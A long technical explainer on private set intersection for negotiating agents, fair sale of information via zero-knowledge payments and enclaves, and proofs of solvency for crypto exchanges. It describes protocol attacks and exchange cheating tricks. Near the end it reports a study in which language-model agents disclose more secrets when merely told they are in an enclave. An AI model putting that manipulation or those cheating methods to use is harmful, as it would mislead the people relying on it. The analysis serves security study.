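If two agents compare hashes of their items to find matches, each can discover the other's whole list when there are few enough possible items to try. A good hash function can't be reversed, but equal items have equal hashes, so an agent can hash every possible item and look for matches. If the items are whole prices from 1 to 127, the buyer can hash all 127 and recover the seller's list. A computer that tries ten million hashes a second can try every ten-digit phone number in about 17 minutes. Adding a random text to each item before hashing doesn't help, because both agents must know the text for their hashes to match.

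The agents therefore need a mask that neither can compute alone. In the Diffie–Hellman version, each agent has a secret exponent. Suppose the buyer accepts deals A and B, and the seller accepts B and C. The hash function maps A, B and C to 4, 16 and 3, and the agents calculate modulo 23. The buyer's exponent is 8 and the seller's is 5.

1. The buyer raises its hashes, 4 and 16, to the power of 8 and sends the results, 9 and 12.
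2. The seller raises these to the power of 5 and returns 8 and 18. It also raises its own hashes, 16 and 3, to the power of 5 and sends 6 and 13.
3. The buyer raises 6 and 13 to the power of 8, which gives 18 and 2.

The number 18 is on both final lists, because raising 16 to the powers of 8 and 5 gives the same result in either order. If the seller returned the buyer's numbers in their original order, the buyer knows that the match is B. If the seller shuffled them, the buyer learns only that there is one match. The buyer can't test a guess about another deal afterwards, because that would require the seller's exponent. As with Schnorr proofs, real systems use a far larger group.

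### Faster protocols

This method needs two exponentiations for every item on either list, which takes tens of seconds for lists of a million. Faster protocols use an oblivious pseudorandom function, which is like a hash function with a secret key. The sender has the key, and the receiver gets the function's outputs, or labels, for its own items without revealing those items to the sender. As Han, Kim and colleagues explain in *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI*, the sender then only has to send the labels of its own items in random order, and the receiver looks for matches.

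Ling, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Than Ever*, do this mostly with ordinary hashing. For two lists of about a million items, the semi-honest version works like this:

1. The receiver makes 80 pairs of random keys. Through oblivious transfer, the sender gets one key from each pair, without the receiver learning which.
2. An item's label has 80 bits, each of which comes from hashing the item with the first key of a pair. The receiver can compute complete labels. The sender can compute only the bits for which it has the first key.
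3. For each of its items, the receiver works out where the second keys would give different bits. It packs these corrections into a table and sends it. Looking up one of the receiver's items gives the right correction, and looking up anything else gives random-looking bits.
4. The sender looks up its own items, corrects the bits for which it has the second key, and sends hashes of the results. The receiver recognises the hashes of shared items. The others mean nothing to it.

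The table doesn't reveal the receiver's items, because each correction depends on a key that the sender lacks. These are the times on a laptop for 1,048,576 items per party:

| Protection against | Local network | 100 megabits per second | 10 megabits per second | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest parties | 0.74 s | 3.3 s | 25.8 s | 30 MB |
| Malicious parties | 0.76 s | 3.8 s | 29.1 s | 36 MB |

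Protection against malicious parties adds very little overhead here, unlike in most joint computations. Rindal and Schoppmann's malicious-secure protocol in *VOLE-PSI* (2021) took 6.2 seconds and used just under 59 megabytes of communication. Reported times depend on the machine. *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE* (2022) reports 0.37 seconds for a semi-honest protocol, but the best protocol of that family took 1.03 seconds on the laptop that Ling and colleagues used.

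### Google's measurement of advertising

One of the best-documented deployments uses the slower Diffie–Hellman method. Google knows who saw an advertisement, and a shop knows who bought the product and for how much. They want to know how many people saw the advertisement and bought the product, and what those people spent in total, but neither wants to hand over its customer data. *On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, describes a system for this that Google had used for several years.

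The two companies mask their customer identifiers as in the example above, and the shop shuffles Google's list before returning it. The shop also attaches a homomorphically encrypted purchase amount to each of its own identifiers. Google finds the matches, adds up their encrypted amounts and sends the encrypted total to the shop, which decrypts it. Both companies learn the number of matches, but neither learns which customers matched.

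Each pair of companies ran the protocol about 1,000 times a day, with around 100,000 items on each side. One run took 8.1 megabytes of traffic and about 74 seconds of computing, at an estimated cost of 0.084 cents. Nobody needed the results immediately, so Google chose the protocol because it was cheap and simple enough to explain easily to the other companies, not for its speed. At cloud prices, sending a gigabyte cost as much as eight hours of computing, and general methods based on garbled circuits would have cost about 20 times as much per run.

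The system assumes semi-honest parties. Ion and colleagues argue that contracts and code audits can discourage cheating, and that semi-honest security still protects the data if someone breaks into one company's records. A total over very few customers could reveal what one of them spent, so in one variant Google can stop before computing the total if too few customers match.

### Which part of the overlap to reveal

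Agents looking for a deal should list complete packages instead of separate terms, because a supplier may accept late payment only at a higher price. Ten prices, five delivery dates, four payment terms and three warranties make 600 packages. Even six terms with ten options each make only a million packages, so computing the intersection is rarely too slow.

The choice of output matters more. Suppose the agents negotiate only a price, in whole numbers. The buyer lists every price up to its limit of 100, and the seller lists every price from its floor of 80 upwards. The two lists have 21 prices in common.

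| Output | What the buyer learns about the floor |
|---|---|
| All the common prices | It is 80 |
| The number of common prices, 21 | It is 80, because 100 − 21 + 1 = 80 |
| The middle common price, 90 | It is 80 |
| A random common price, such as 87 | It is at most 87 |
| Whether there is a common price | It is at most 100 |

The first three outputs fully reveal the floor. With packages, the number of matches reveals less, because the lists are not simple ranges. But a buyer that sees the whole overlap can insist on the package it likes best, knowing the seller would accept it, and can start from there in the next negotiation. A random pick reveals less, though it gives each agent a reason to leave out its less attractive packages.

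The agents can use a variant called circuit PSI to output a single package. It gives them secret shares that encode whether each item is on both lists, along with shares of any values attached to the items, such as points for how much each agent likes a package. A joint computation can then select a package by any rule the agents agree on. The version that Ling and colleagues built is secure only against semi-honest parties, and they consider the one known malicious-secure version too slow to be practical.

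### Ranked preferences and larger groups

Neugebauer, Meyer and Wetzel (2011), in *Fair and Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Protocols for Reconciling Ordered Input Sets (Extended version)*, presented the first protocols that let more than two parties privately find the common item they jointly prefer. In one version, the item with the highest total score wins. In another, the winner is the item whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three firms rank four delivery schedules, with 4 points for the best:

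| Schedule | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The first rule selects W, which Firm 3 likes least, and the second selects X. The 2011 protocols assume semi-honest parties, but *Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Reconciliation Secure in the Malicious Model (Extended version)* (Neugebauer, Brutschy and colleagues, 2013) adds zero-knowledge proofs to protect against malicious ones. The closest precedent for contract terms is *New Advances on Privacy-Preserving Policy Reconciliation* (Meyer, Wetzel and Ioannidis, 2010), in which organisations privately compare the rules under which they would work together.

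Ling, Tang and colleagues (2026) present a protocol for unranked lists in *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function*. It tolerates any group of malicious parties that doesn't include both the designated sender and the designated receiver, so the guarantee fails if one operator secretly runs both agents.

Rankings can also leak through the results when a group repeats the matching. A matching of buyers with sellers is stable if no buyer and seller would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. *Privacy Attacks on Stable Marriage* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) shows that colluding sellers can discover every buyer's favourite seller, whatever algorithm produces the stable matching. In each round, all the sellers rank the same buyer first. A stable matching must then give that buyer its favourite, because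 otherwise the two would prefer each other. With ten buyers and ten sellers, this takes ten rounds. Under one version of the standard algorithm, 100 rounds are enough to reveal every buyer's complete ranking, provided the buyers don't change their rankings during those rounds.

### Entering every possible deal

A seller that wants to learn the buyer's whole list can enter all 600 packages. The overlap is then everything the buyer would accept. Protection against malicious parties doesn't prevent this or other false inputs.

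The agents can limit the length of the lists. With a limit of 100, a seller can't enter the whole menu of 600 packages at once, but it can test the 100 it cares about most, or cover the whole menu in six runs. A cheating receiver can also exceed the limit slightly. The table of corrections in the fast protocols has spare room, typically 3 to 30 percent in recent designs, and Han and colleagues point out that filling it with extra items takes the receiver almost no extra work. A receiver that declares 100 packages could therefore test up to 130.

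Han and colleagues also found that a cheat can fit in more items than earlier security proofs allowed, by searching a huge number of possible items for ones whose corrections fit together. A menu of 600 is too small for such a search. For larger sets of possible items, they suggest longer hashes, a fresh random text from the sender so the search can't start early, and a time limit for the receiver's reply. Ling and colleagues adopt the random text but reject the time limit, because any realistic limit would be longer than the protocol takes.

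Another remedy is to accept only certified items. In some protocols, a trusted authority signs each of one party's items, while *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) checks the inputs of all parties. This works for customer records or invoices, since a company can't get a signature for a customer it doesn't have. It doesn't work well for deals, because no outside source can certify which ones a party would accept or what its reservation price is.

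The agents could also reveal the overlap only if it contains, say, at least ten packages. This stops a party from testing one package at a time, unless it already knows nine that the other accepts and adds them to its list. But it doesn't stop a seller from entering the whole menu, because a longer list makes the overlap larger.

An agent that can run the protocol repeatedly can find out which items the other party has, even if each run reveals only the number of matches. *AnonPSI* (2023) describes how an attacker can do this by choosing its lists. For example, it could enter half of the menu, then half of that half, and stop dividing a group once none or all of its items match. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) has the parties add dummy items to make the number of matches noisy, but the method assumes that they are semi-honest. The protection also weakens with each run, as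 it does with other noisy answers.

For deals, making the result binding may work better. The protocol would run once, pick one common package at random and commit both agents to it. A seller that enters all 600 packages would then learn only one that the buyer accepts, and might have to deliver it at a loss. This requires a way to enforce the contract, and it doesn't stop a seller that can afford to break it.

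### The same term in different words

All these protocols compare items character by character. "Payment within 30 days" and "net 30" mean the same thing but have different hashes, so the agents could miss a deal both would accept. Some protocols tolerate spelling mistakes and small formatting differences, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* notes that even these can't match records by meaning, and instead runs a language model in an enclave.

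The agents can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance on a menu with a code for every option. Google and its partners had a similar advantage because their lists already used the same kind of identifier. But a menu can't include a clause that nobody thought of, and it gives a dishonest agent a complete list of packages to enter.

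## Selling information the buyer has not seen

Information is hard to sell because a buyer cannot tell what it is worth before seeing it, and no longer needs to pay after seeing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in a 1962 essay on how economies pay for invention. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, summarize the stalemate as "I won't tell you until you pay" and "I won't pay until I know".

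The paradox combines two problems, fair exchange and valuation. Fair exchange is the problem when Alice wants the solution to a Sudoku puzzle and Bob has it. She knows what a solution is worth to her and can easily check one, but if Bob sends it first, she may not pay, and if she pays first, he may not send it. Valuation is the problem when Bob offers a tip about a company. An escrow agent could make sure that the tip and the money change hands together, but Alice still wouldn't know how much to offer.

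Contracts help only partly. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) points out that an inventor who relies on a patent or a non-disclosure agreement has to detect misuse, gather evidence and go to court, and that knowledge is hard to monitor once someone else has it.

### Selling a key instead of an answer

Two parties alone cannot guarantee a fair exchange, as Cleve's theorem implies, but a blockchain can act as the third party. In 2011, the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed a method called zero-knowledge contingent payment, which Bitcoin Wiki's *Zero Knowledge Contingent Payment* describes. It works like this:

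1. Alice writes a program that checks whether an answer is valid. She doesn't need to know how to find one.
2. Bob encrypts his answer with a random key. He sends Alice the encrypted answer and the hash of the key.
3. He proves in zero knowledge that the key with this hash decrypts the message to an answer that her program accepts.
4. Alice locks a claim-or-refund payment on the blockchain. Bob has about a day to collect it by publishing the key and signing with his own private key.
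5. Bob publishes the key and collects the payment, and Alice decrypts the answer.

The proof stops Bob from selling a wrong answer, and the signature stops an onlooker from copying the key out of Bob's message and claiming the money first. Anyone can read the key afterwards, but only Alice has the encrypted answer. The puzzle stays off the blockchain, so the scheme works with Bitcoin's payment scripts, which can check a hash but not a Sudoku solution.

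Proof systems took almost five years to become practical enough. In February 2016, Bitcoin Core (2016) published Maxwell's announcement of the first sale. Maxwell, who was in California, paid Sean Bowe 0.10 bitcoin for the solution to a 16×16 Sudoku. Bowe had written most of the software and was demonstrating it live at a conference in Barbados. The proof took about 20 seconds to make on a laptop and a few milliseconds to check.

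### A buyer that looks before paying

Bowe's software used a SNARK that needs a trusted setup. Maxwell let the buyer run the setup, because the proof only had to convince the buyer. On the day of the announcement, Sergio Demian Lerner asked whether the person who ran the setup could extract information from a proof. Maxwell (2016), in *The first successful Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payment*, replied that the secrecy was information-theoretic, meaning even unlimited computing power could not break it. He added a caveat about the implementation.

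The problem was in the implementation. Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017) explains that soundness protects the buyer from a false proof and zero knowledge protects the seller from giving away the answer. A buyer that runs the setup can rely on soundness but can also choose parameters that destroy zero knowledge.

In *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*, Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues wrote a malicious buyer program that did this to Bowe's unmodified seller program. For each cell of a 9×9 puzzle, the circuit has nine secret values, one per digit. The value is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Parts of the proof are sums of these secret values, each multiplied by a parameter from the setup. The malicious buyer sets these parameters to zero except for those that belong to one guess, such as "the top left cell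 is 7", so the proof reveals whether the guess is right. Without paying, the buyer learns the digit with probability 1/9 and otherwise rules one out. The seller's program tested each proof before sending it, which stopped an earlier version of the attack but did not detect this version.

Buyer and seller can fix the method by generating the parameters together in a secure computation, and can reuse those parameters in later sales. In Electric Coin Company's *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited*, Bowe calls such a protocol the most secure option. The seller can instead check the buyer's parameters thoroughly. Campanelli and colleagues estimated that this would take at least 805,000 checks of 4.5 milliseconds each, or about an hour, for a proof that takes 5.5 seconds to make.

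They also looked at sales in which the buyer wants the proof itself. Suppose a customer pays a storage company for evidence that it still has the customer's files. If the company first proves that it has this evidence, the customer learns that the files are still there and can leave without paying. Similarly, a software firm may benefit from learning that a bug exists, even before it sees the bug, because it can delay a release.

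Campanelli and colleagues therefore made payment part of the proof. The company picks a random number and sends the customer a value y. If the company's evidence is valid, y is the standard hash of the number. Otherwise, y comes from a different hash function. The company proves that it followed this rule without revealing which function it used. The customer then offers money to whoever publishes a number whose standard hash is y. Only a company with valid evidence can collect, so the customer learns that the evidence is valid when the company collects.

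They used the same trick to build a faster repair for the Sudoku sale, with a proof that takes 10.9 seconds and only a few simple checks of the parameters. These checks ensure only that the buyer can't tell which of several possible witnesses the seller used, which is a weaker guarantee than zero knowledge. Fuchsbauer (2019), in *WI is Not Enough*, showed that the efficient repairs are also flawed. Sellers can still use a joint setup, the slow checks, or a transparent proof system, which has no secret parameters. Abadi, Murdoch and Zacharias, in *Recurring Contingent Service Payment*, found that the protocols for storage companies can also waste the seller's resources and leak information in real time.

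### Refunds and samples instead of proofs

FairSwap, which Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust published in 2018, refunds Alice if she can show that Bob's answer is bad, so Bob doesn't have to prove beforehand that it is good. Bob encrypts his answer along with every intermediate result of Alice's checking program, and commits to all of it with a single hash. Alice locks her payment, Bob publishes the key, and Alice decrypts everything and repeats the calculation. If she finds a wrong step, she sends that step to a program on the blockchain, with a chain of hashes showing that it came from Bob. The program recalculates the step and refunds her. If she doesn't complain before a deadline, Bob gets the money.

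This replaces the computationally heavy proof with ordinary hashing, so it suits large files, and it needs no trusted setup. Even with a million steps, the chain has only about 20 hashes. But Alice has to be online to complain in time, and the blockchain must support more complex programs than Bitcoin's scripts. If Bob cheats, he loses only the sale, unless he has to put down a deposit.

Unlike both of those methods, PayPub, which Peter Todd proposed in 2014, doesn't need a checking program. It shows the buyer a random sample of the data, and the seller has to unlock the rest to collect the payment. A person can judge the sample, but the seller may get away with some cheating. If 100 of 1,000 documents are worthless, a sample of 20 contains none of them about 12 percent of the time. If only one document is valuable, the sample misses it 98 percent of the time.

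### When no program can say what is valuable

Zero-knowledge contingent payment makes exchange fair for any answer that a program can check. Bitcoin Wiki gives the examples of a password that produces a given hash and an input that makes another program malfunction. It also suggests a program that decides whether the buyer would find a piece of music beautiful. A neural network could attempt this, but the seller would need to know the network to make the proof, and could then compose a piece that the network wrongly rates as beautiful.

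*Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no check with a score. An AI agent sends a question to several providers, scores their encrypted documents without reading them, and buys the best one with a hash-locked payment. Locking and collecting the payment costs about 7 cents. The score is a dot product, which measures how closely two lists of numbers match, so it may show that a document is on topic but not that it is true or new to the buyer. The agent also has to compute a hash of each encrypted document so that the provider can't swap it later. This took 87 seconds for 32 bytes. The time grows roughly in proportion to length, so a page of 2,000 characters would take about an hour and a half.

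More proofs don't necessarily help the buyer. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and gets a proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds while using little gasoline. The proof is correct, but the item is an elephant, and the buyer didn't think to ask how much water it drinks. To ask the right questions, a buyer needs to know roughly what the item is. A proven property can also be valuable information in itself. During the Second World War, if rival programmes had heard that someone had achieved a nuclear chain reaction, they would have known which approaches to abandon.

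### A buyer that inspects and forgets

A program, unlike a person, can inspect an idea and then reliably forget it. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built a simulated market on this principle in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*. A buyer's agent posts a question and a budget, and sellers' agents reply with priced passages that the buyer's agent can read in full. The buyer's agent keeps the passages it buys, and the market erases the rest from the agent's memory. In tests with passages from 725 research papers, agents that could inspect passages produced better answers than agents that saw only information such as titles. Sellers had to trust the market's operator to make sure that agents forgot the passages they didn't buy.

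Stephenson and colleagues put both agents in an enclave instead. Suppose an invention would be worth 100 with an investor's help but only 20 if the inventor developed it alone. In their model, an investor who has seen the invention can simply take it, so without protection the inventor reveals nothing and earns 20. With the enclave, the sale works as follows:

1. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the secret.
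2. The inventor's agent shows the secret to the investor's agent, and they bargain.
3. If both accept, the enclave releases the secret to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, it deletes everything.

If the agents split the gain of 80 equally, the price is 60, and each side is 40 better off than without a deal. Stephenson and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium is then full disclosure and a sale. The proof assumes that the enclave is secure and the agents are loyal. It also assumes that the investor's agent can correctly judge the invention's value, which removes most of the valuation problem.

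Stephenson and colleagues also consider agents that make mistakes. Suppose inventions are worth anything from 0 to 100, the right price is 60 percent of the value, and the investor's agent offers too much or too little by a random amount. Without a spending limit, the investor profits on average only if the errors stay below 40. A limit of 60, the right price for the best invention, raises that threshold to 60. But half of the deals fail, because the inventor's agent rejects every offer that is too low. Stephenson and colleagues say their safeguards preserve most of the gains from trade, but that seems too optimistic for this version of the model.

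The inventor can protect against dishonest enclave providers by splitting the secret among five of them, so that any three could rebuild it. Stephenson and colleagues estimate that this protects secrets worth up to about $1 billion. They assume that three colluding providers have a 4.4 percent chance of getting caught, and that each would lose $7.5 billion if caught. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result depends heavily on them. If larger conspiracies were no easier to detect than separate break-ins, the same formula would give about $340 million.

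It is also hard to guarantee that an agent forgets what it has seen. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) notes that the secure modes of the H100 and H200, two Nvidia AI chips, don't ensure that a model keeps nothing between sessions. Even a refusal can leak information. An investor could tell its agent to refuse exactly when a recipe contains lithium, and would then learn from a refusal that it does, without paying. To prevent that, the inventor would have to approve the agent's instructions.

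Agents may not take advantage of the protection either. Bottazzi and Park had ten language models answer an investor's questions about inventions, and another model scored how much they disclosed, from 0 to 1:

| Evidence the inventor's agent received | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that it is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| A statement that it is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| The same statement and a valid attestation | 0.47 |
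| The same statement and a failed attestation | 0.09 |

Claiming to use an enclave had most of the effect of proving it, so a dishonest investor could get many agents to disclose more just by mentioning one. A valid attestation increased disclosure in seven models but reduced it in three, and GPT-4o disclosed 71 percent less. The test used no real enclave, and newer models may do better. An inventor also doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgement. Ordinary software can check the attestation before releasing the secret, and the inventor can instruct the agent to disclose everything.

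A harder problem remains even if the agents and the enclave work perfectly, because the seller chooses what to show. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example with numbers that could describe a tip about a new drug. The buyer thinks the drug has a 10 percent chance of approval. The seller knows of a promising trial, which would raise the buyer's estimate to 40 percent, and of a flaw in that trial, which would lower it again to 20 percent. If the buyer is rewarded by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the trial alone seems to be worth

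0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The same calculation gives about 0.04 when it includes the flaw. The seller therefore earns more by hiding the flaw, even though the buyer has inspected everything the seller offered.

Their remedy is recursive inspection. Before deciding on the tip, the buyer's agent can inspect and buy information about it, then information about that information, down to a fixed depth. It must keep what it buys at every level. For example, an agent choosing dinner might learn that raw legumes are toxic, and then that boiling removes the toxin. If it forgot the second fact after using it to judge the first, it would avoid legumes altogether. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that an agent that hasn't yet seen any offers should prefer their protocol to any other in which decisions depend only on purchased information. But the method doesn't help if only the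 seller knows about a flaw in the tip, because someone has to offer the correction.

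## Proving that a custodian is solvent

Many owners of cryptocurrency leave their coins with an exchange, which acts as custodian. The exchange pools the coins in a few large accounts and records in its own database how much it owes each customer. It is solvent if its assets are at least equal to what it owes (its liabilities). Customers can see neither figure for themselves, so an exchange that has secretly lost coins can keep operating until customers try to withdraw more than it has left.

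*Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) divides the claim of solvency into a proof of assets, a proof of liabilities and a proof that the assets cover the liabilities. A proof of assets alone does not show that a custodian is solvent. In 2011, the exchange Mt. Gox moved more than 420,000 bitcoins in a single transaction to show doubtful customers that it had them. It proved nothing about its debts, and it later collapsed after losing more than $450 million of its customers' assets.

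### A tree of balances

An exchange can fairly easily prove its assets on a public blockchain. It signs a message with the private key of each of its addresses, and anyone can look up the balances. Its liabilities, however, appear only in its own database. Gregory Maxwell proposed letting customers check them with a Merkle sum tree, a tree of hashes in which every node also stores the total of the customer balances below it.

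Suppose Alice has 5 bitcoins at the exchange, Bob has 3, Carol has 8 and Dan has 4. The exchange hashes each balance together with the customer's ID and a random number. It then joins Alice's and Bob's entries in a node that contains their total, 8, and a hash of that total and the two entries' hashes. Carol's and Dan's entries are joined in the same way, with a total of 12. The top node, or root, joins these two nodes and has a total of 20. The exchange publishes the root, which commits the exchange to the whole tree.

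To check her balance, Alice needs her random number, Bob's entry and the node for Carol and Dan:

1. She hashes her balance of 5 with her ID and the random number.
2. She adds 5 and 3, and hashes the total of 8 with her own hash and Bob's.
3. She adds 8 and 12, hashes the total of 20 with the two hashes below it, and compares the result with the published root.

If they match, the total of 20 includes her 5 bitcoins. But she also learns that some other customer has exactly 3 bitcoins, and everyone learns the exchange's total debt.

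Now suppose the exchange has only 12 bitcoins. Leaving out Dan, who never checks, would reduce the total only to 16, so the exchange records his balance as −4 instead. The node for Carol and Dan then totals 4, and the root totals 12. Alice and Bob notice nothing wrong, because 8 + 4 = 12. Carol would see the −4 next to her own entry only if she checked.

Another weakness of Maxwell's original tree is that each node's hash covers the total of the two balances below it but not each balance separately. If Alice and Bob both had 5 bitcoins, the exchange could tell each of them that the other had 0, and count 5 instead of 10. Both would add 5 and 0 and get the same hash. Later designs prevent this by including each balance separately in the hash.

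### How Provisions hides the figures

Provisions, the system that Dagher and colleagues built, hides each balance in a Pedersen commitment and adds a range proof that the balance is not negative. The exchange can still invent customers, but they can only increase its apparent debt. The full proof has three parts:

1. **Liabilities.** For each customer, the exchange publishes a commitment to the balance and an identifier, which is a hash of the username and a random number. Multiplying the commitments gives a commitment to the total debt. Customers log in to get the random numbers for their own entries, and checking an entry takes less than 10 milliseconds.
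2. **Assets.** The exchange lists a large number of Bitcoin public keys, including its own. For each key, it commits either to the balance on the blockchain or to 0, and proves that it chose the balance only if it knows the private key. Multiplying these commitments gives a commitment to its total assets.
3. **Solvency.** Dividing the second total by the first gives a commitment to the difference. The exchange proves that the difference is 0 or, if it has a surplus, that the difference is not negative.

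Outsiders learn neither total, and they can't tell which addresses belong to the exchange. They can count the entries, but the exchange can hide how many real customers it has by adding dummy ones with a balance of 0.

In tests with up to 2 million customers, one server needed a few hours, and the proof took up less than 20 gigabytes. Range proofs made digit by digit accounted for most of that space. Bulletproofs, published three years later, would reduce each customer's share from nearly 10 kilobytes to less than 700 bytes. Provisions requires computing with private keys that an exchange should normally keep offline, and it doesn't support addresses that need several signatures.

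### What exchanges have published since FTX

As the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the founder of its rival Binance announced that Binance would publish "proof of reserves" (Schwartz, *Binance says ‘proof of reserves’ can restore trust in the crypto industry*, 2022). By late December, BitMEX, Bybit, Gate.io, Kraken and OKX also had such systems, according to Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022). Most of these exchanges hired an outside firm to examine the deposits, and many let customers check a tree themselves. In February 2023, Binance added zkSNARKs to keep balances private and rule out negative ones.

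Several exchanges now publish proofs of reserves about once a month. OKX had completed 45 monthly snapshots in a row by July 2026, according to Wise (2026), in *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years*. Bybit published its 27th report in November 2025, which the security firm Hacken verified, according to Bybit (2025). Its 41st report, a year later, covered $17.3 billion in assets, according to Bybit (2026). Bitget covers 19 assets and reports reserves of 122 percent, according to Mehta (2026), in *Bitget Boosts Proof of Reserves To 19 Crypto Assets*. Crypto.com has published only one report on its whole platform, in December 2022.

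The reserve ratios are hard to compare. TradeInformer's *Binance updates Proof of Reserves policy in “commitment to transparency”* explains that Binance began including its own assets among the account balances in January 2026 because leaving them out had inflated its ratio. If an exchange holds 100 coins for customers and 20 of its own, its ratio is 120 percent under the old method and 100 percent under the new one.

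Most of these reports are not audits. The accounting firm Mazars carried out only "non-audit procedures" for Crypto.com, and a week after its report, it suspended all its work for crypto companies. In 2015, US state bank supervisors proposed requiring exchanges to demonstrate solvency, preferably with cryptographic proofs. But Crypto.com has operated for almost four years without a new report, which suggests that its regulators don't insist on one.

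### Flaws in the deployed systems

*Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) found that several well-known exchanges had implemented their proofs incorrectly. One error was shortening hashes to 8 bytes. An exchange that tried about five billion entries, which would take less than ten minutes at ten million tries a second, would probably find two with the same shortened hash. It could then show the two entries to different customers but count only one. Another error was failing to guarantee unique customer IDs, which lets an exchange point two customers with equal balances to the same entry.

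Binance's system was harder to design because Binance also lends to its customers, and their debts reduce what it owes. The circuit has to check that no customer's debts exceed their assets, because otherwise a fake customer with only debts would work like a negative balance. Four days after launch, Hacken found that the circuit didn't check whether prices were within a valid range. An extremely high price made the numbers overflow, so the check on debts no longer worked. Binance could have understated its liabilities without anyone noticing by changing a price for a single batch of 864 customers. Hacken (2023) also describes an overflow in the totals, where two debts of 2⁶³ add up to 2⁶⁴, one more than the largest number the program could store. Binance fixed both bugs.

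Enrico Bottazzi of the research organisation Privacy Scaling Explorations found a loophole that doesn't depend on an overflow, according to ForkLog's *Expert Identifies Vulnerability in Binance’s Reserve Audit Mechanism*. It uses dummy customers that own assets few people trade and owe assets that are easy to sell. Suppose an exchange owes its customers $100 million in bitcoin but has only $60 million. It invents a customer that owns $50 million of an obscure token and owes $40 million in bitcoin. This customer's assets exceed its debts, so it passes the check, and the exchange's net bitcoin liabilities fall to $60 million. The exchange must also show that it holds the obscure tokens, which costs almost nothing if it issued them itself. The proof is then valid, but the real customers can't all withdraw their bitcoin.

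### Debts that nobody checks

An exchange can also leave real customers out of the tree. If each of k omitted customers checks with probability p, the exchange gets caught with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026), in *LPOR*, calculate this for an exchange that omits 100 of its ten million customers:

| Share of customers who check | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 9.5 percent |
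| 1 percent | 63 percent |
| 5 percent | 99.4 percent |

Kim and colleagues assume that at most 0.1 percent of customers check a Merkle tree, because it takes special software. Their alternative splits balances into standard amounts, such as 1 or 0.1 bitcoin, and publishes them all in a table under pseudonyms. Customers can look for their own amounts and add up the total. The researchers expect 0.5 to 5 percent of customers to do so, but have not tested this with real customers.

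The formula also assumes that the exchange can't guess who will check. Customers usually start the check on the exchange's own website, so the exchange knows who has never done it. Jump Crypto describes an exchange that takes a day to deliver each proof and uses the time to add the customers who asked for one. In another of its examples, 1 percent of customers check. If the exchange can't predict which ones and a single complaint exposes it, it can take the deposits of only 10 customers and still have a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. If it can predict them almost perfectly and nobody acts until there are 50 complaints, it can take the deposits of about 412,000.

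An exchange could send proofs to all customers automatically, and a browser extension could check them in the background. But a customer who finds an error can't prove it to anyone else. Customers give orders with a password instead of a digital signature, so the exchange can claim that the customer withdrew the missing money. Dagher and colleagues think that resolving such disputes will probably require regulation. Auditors could also open ordinary accounts under cover, as Jump Crypto suggests, because people would take an auditor's complaint more seriously than a customer's.

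### Borrowed coins and shared keys

A proof of assets covers a single moment, so an exchange can pass by borrowing coins for a day. At 10 percent annual interest, borrowing $1 billion for a day costs about $274,000. Doing this for 12 monthly snapshots would cost about $3.3 million a year, whereas keeping the loan all year would cost $100 million. More frequent or unpredictable snapshots would therefore make passing this way much more expensive. Dagher and colleagues also suggest proving that some of the coins have not moved for a certain period.

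The lender can get around that by sharing its private keys and leaving the coins where they are. If the lender is another exchange, both can count the same coins. An extension of Provisions detects this by having each exchange publish an extra number for every key it uses. In the small group from the section on zero-knowledge proofs, the private key 7 has the public key 2⁷, or 13 modulo 23. The extra number is calculated from the same private key with a different base. If the base is 6, the number is 6⁷, or 3 modulo 23, and two exchanges that use the same key must both publish 3. In a group of realistic size, nobody can tell which public key the extra number belongs to. The exchanges must all make their proofs for the same block of the blockchain, or they could move the coins to a new key between proofs.

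This works only among exchanges that take part. A private investor who shares a key publishes no list, and no proof can show that the exchange is the only one with the key. Even sole control wouldn't show that the exchange owns the coins, so an auditor has to look for the agreement behind them. The law could also give customers a claim on any coins that an exchange counts in its proof, which would make lenders more reluctant to help.

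### Loans outside the blockchain

A tree of customer balances doesn't show whether an exchange has pledged its coins as security for a loan or owes money to banks, suppliers and employees. Wise points out that Crypto.com's report came without an audited statement that its assets were free of such claims. Signed statements from lenders don't solve this, because the exchange can leave some of them out of its proof.

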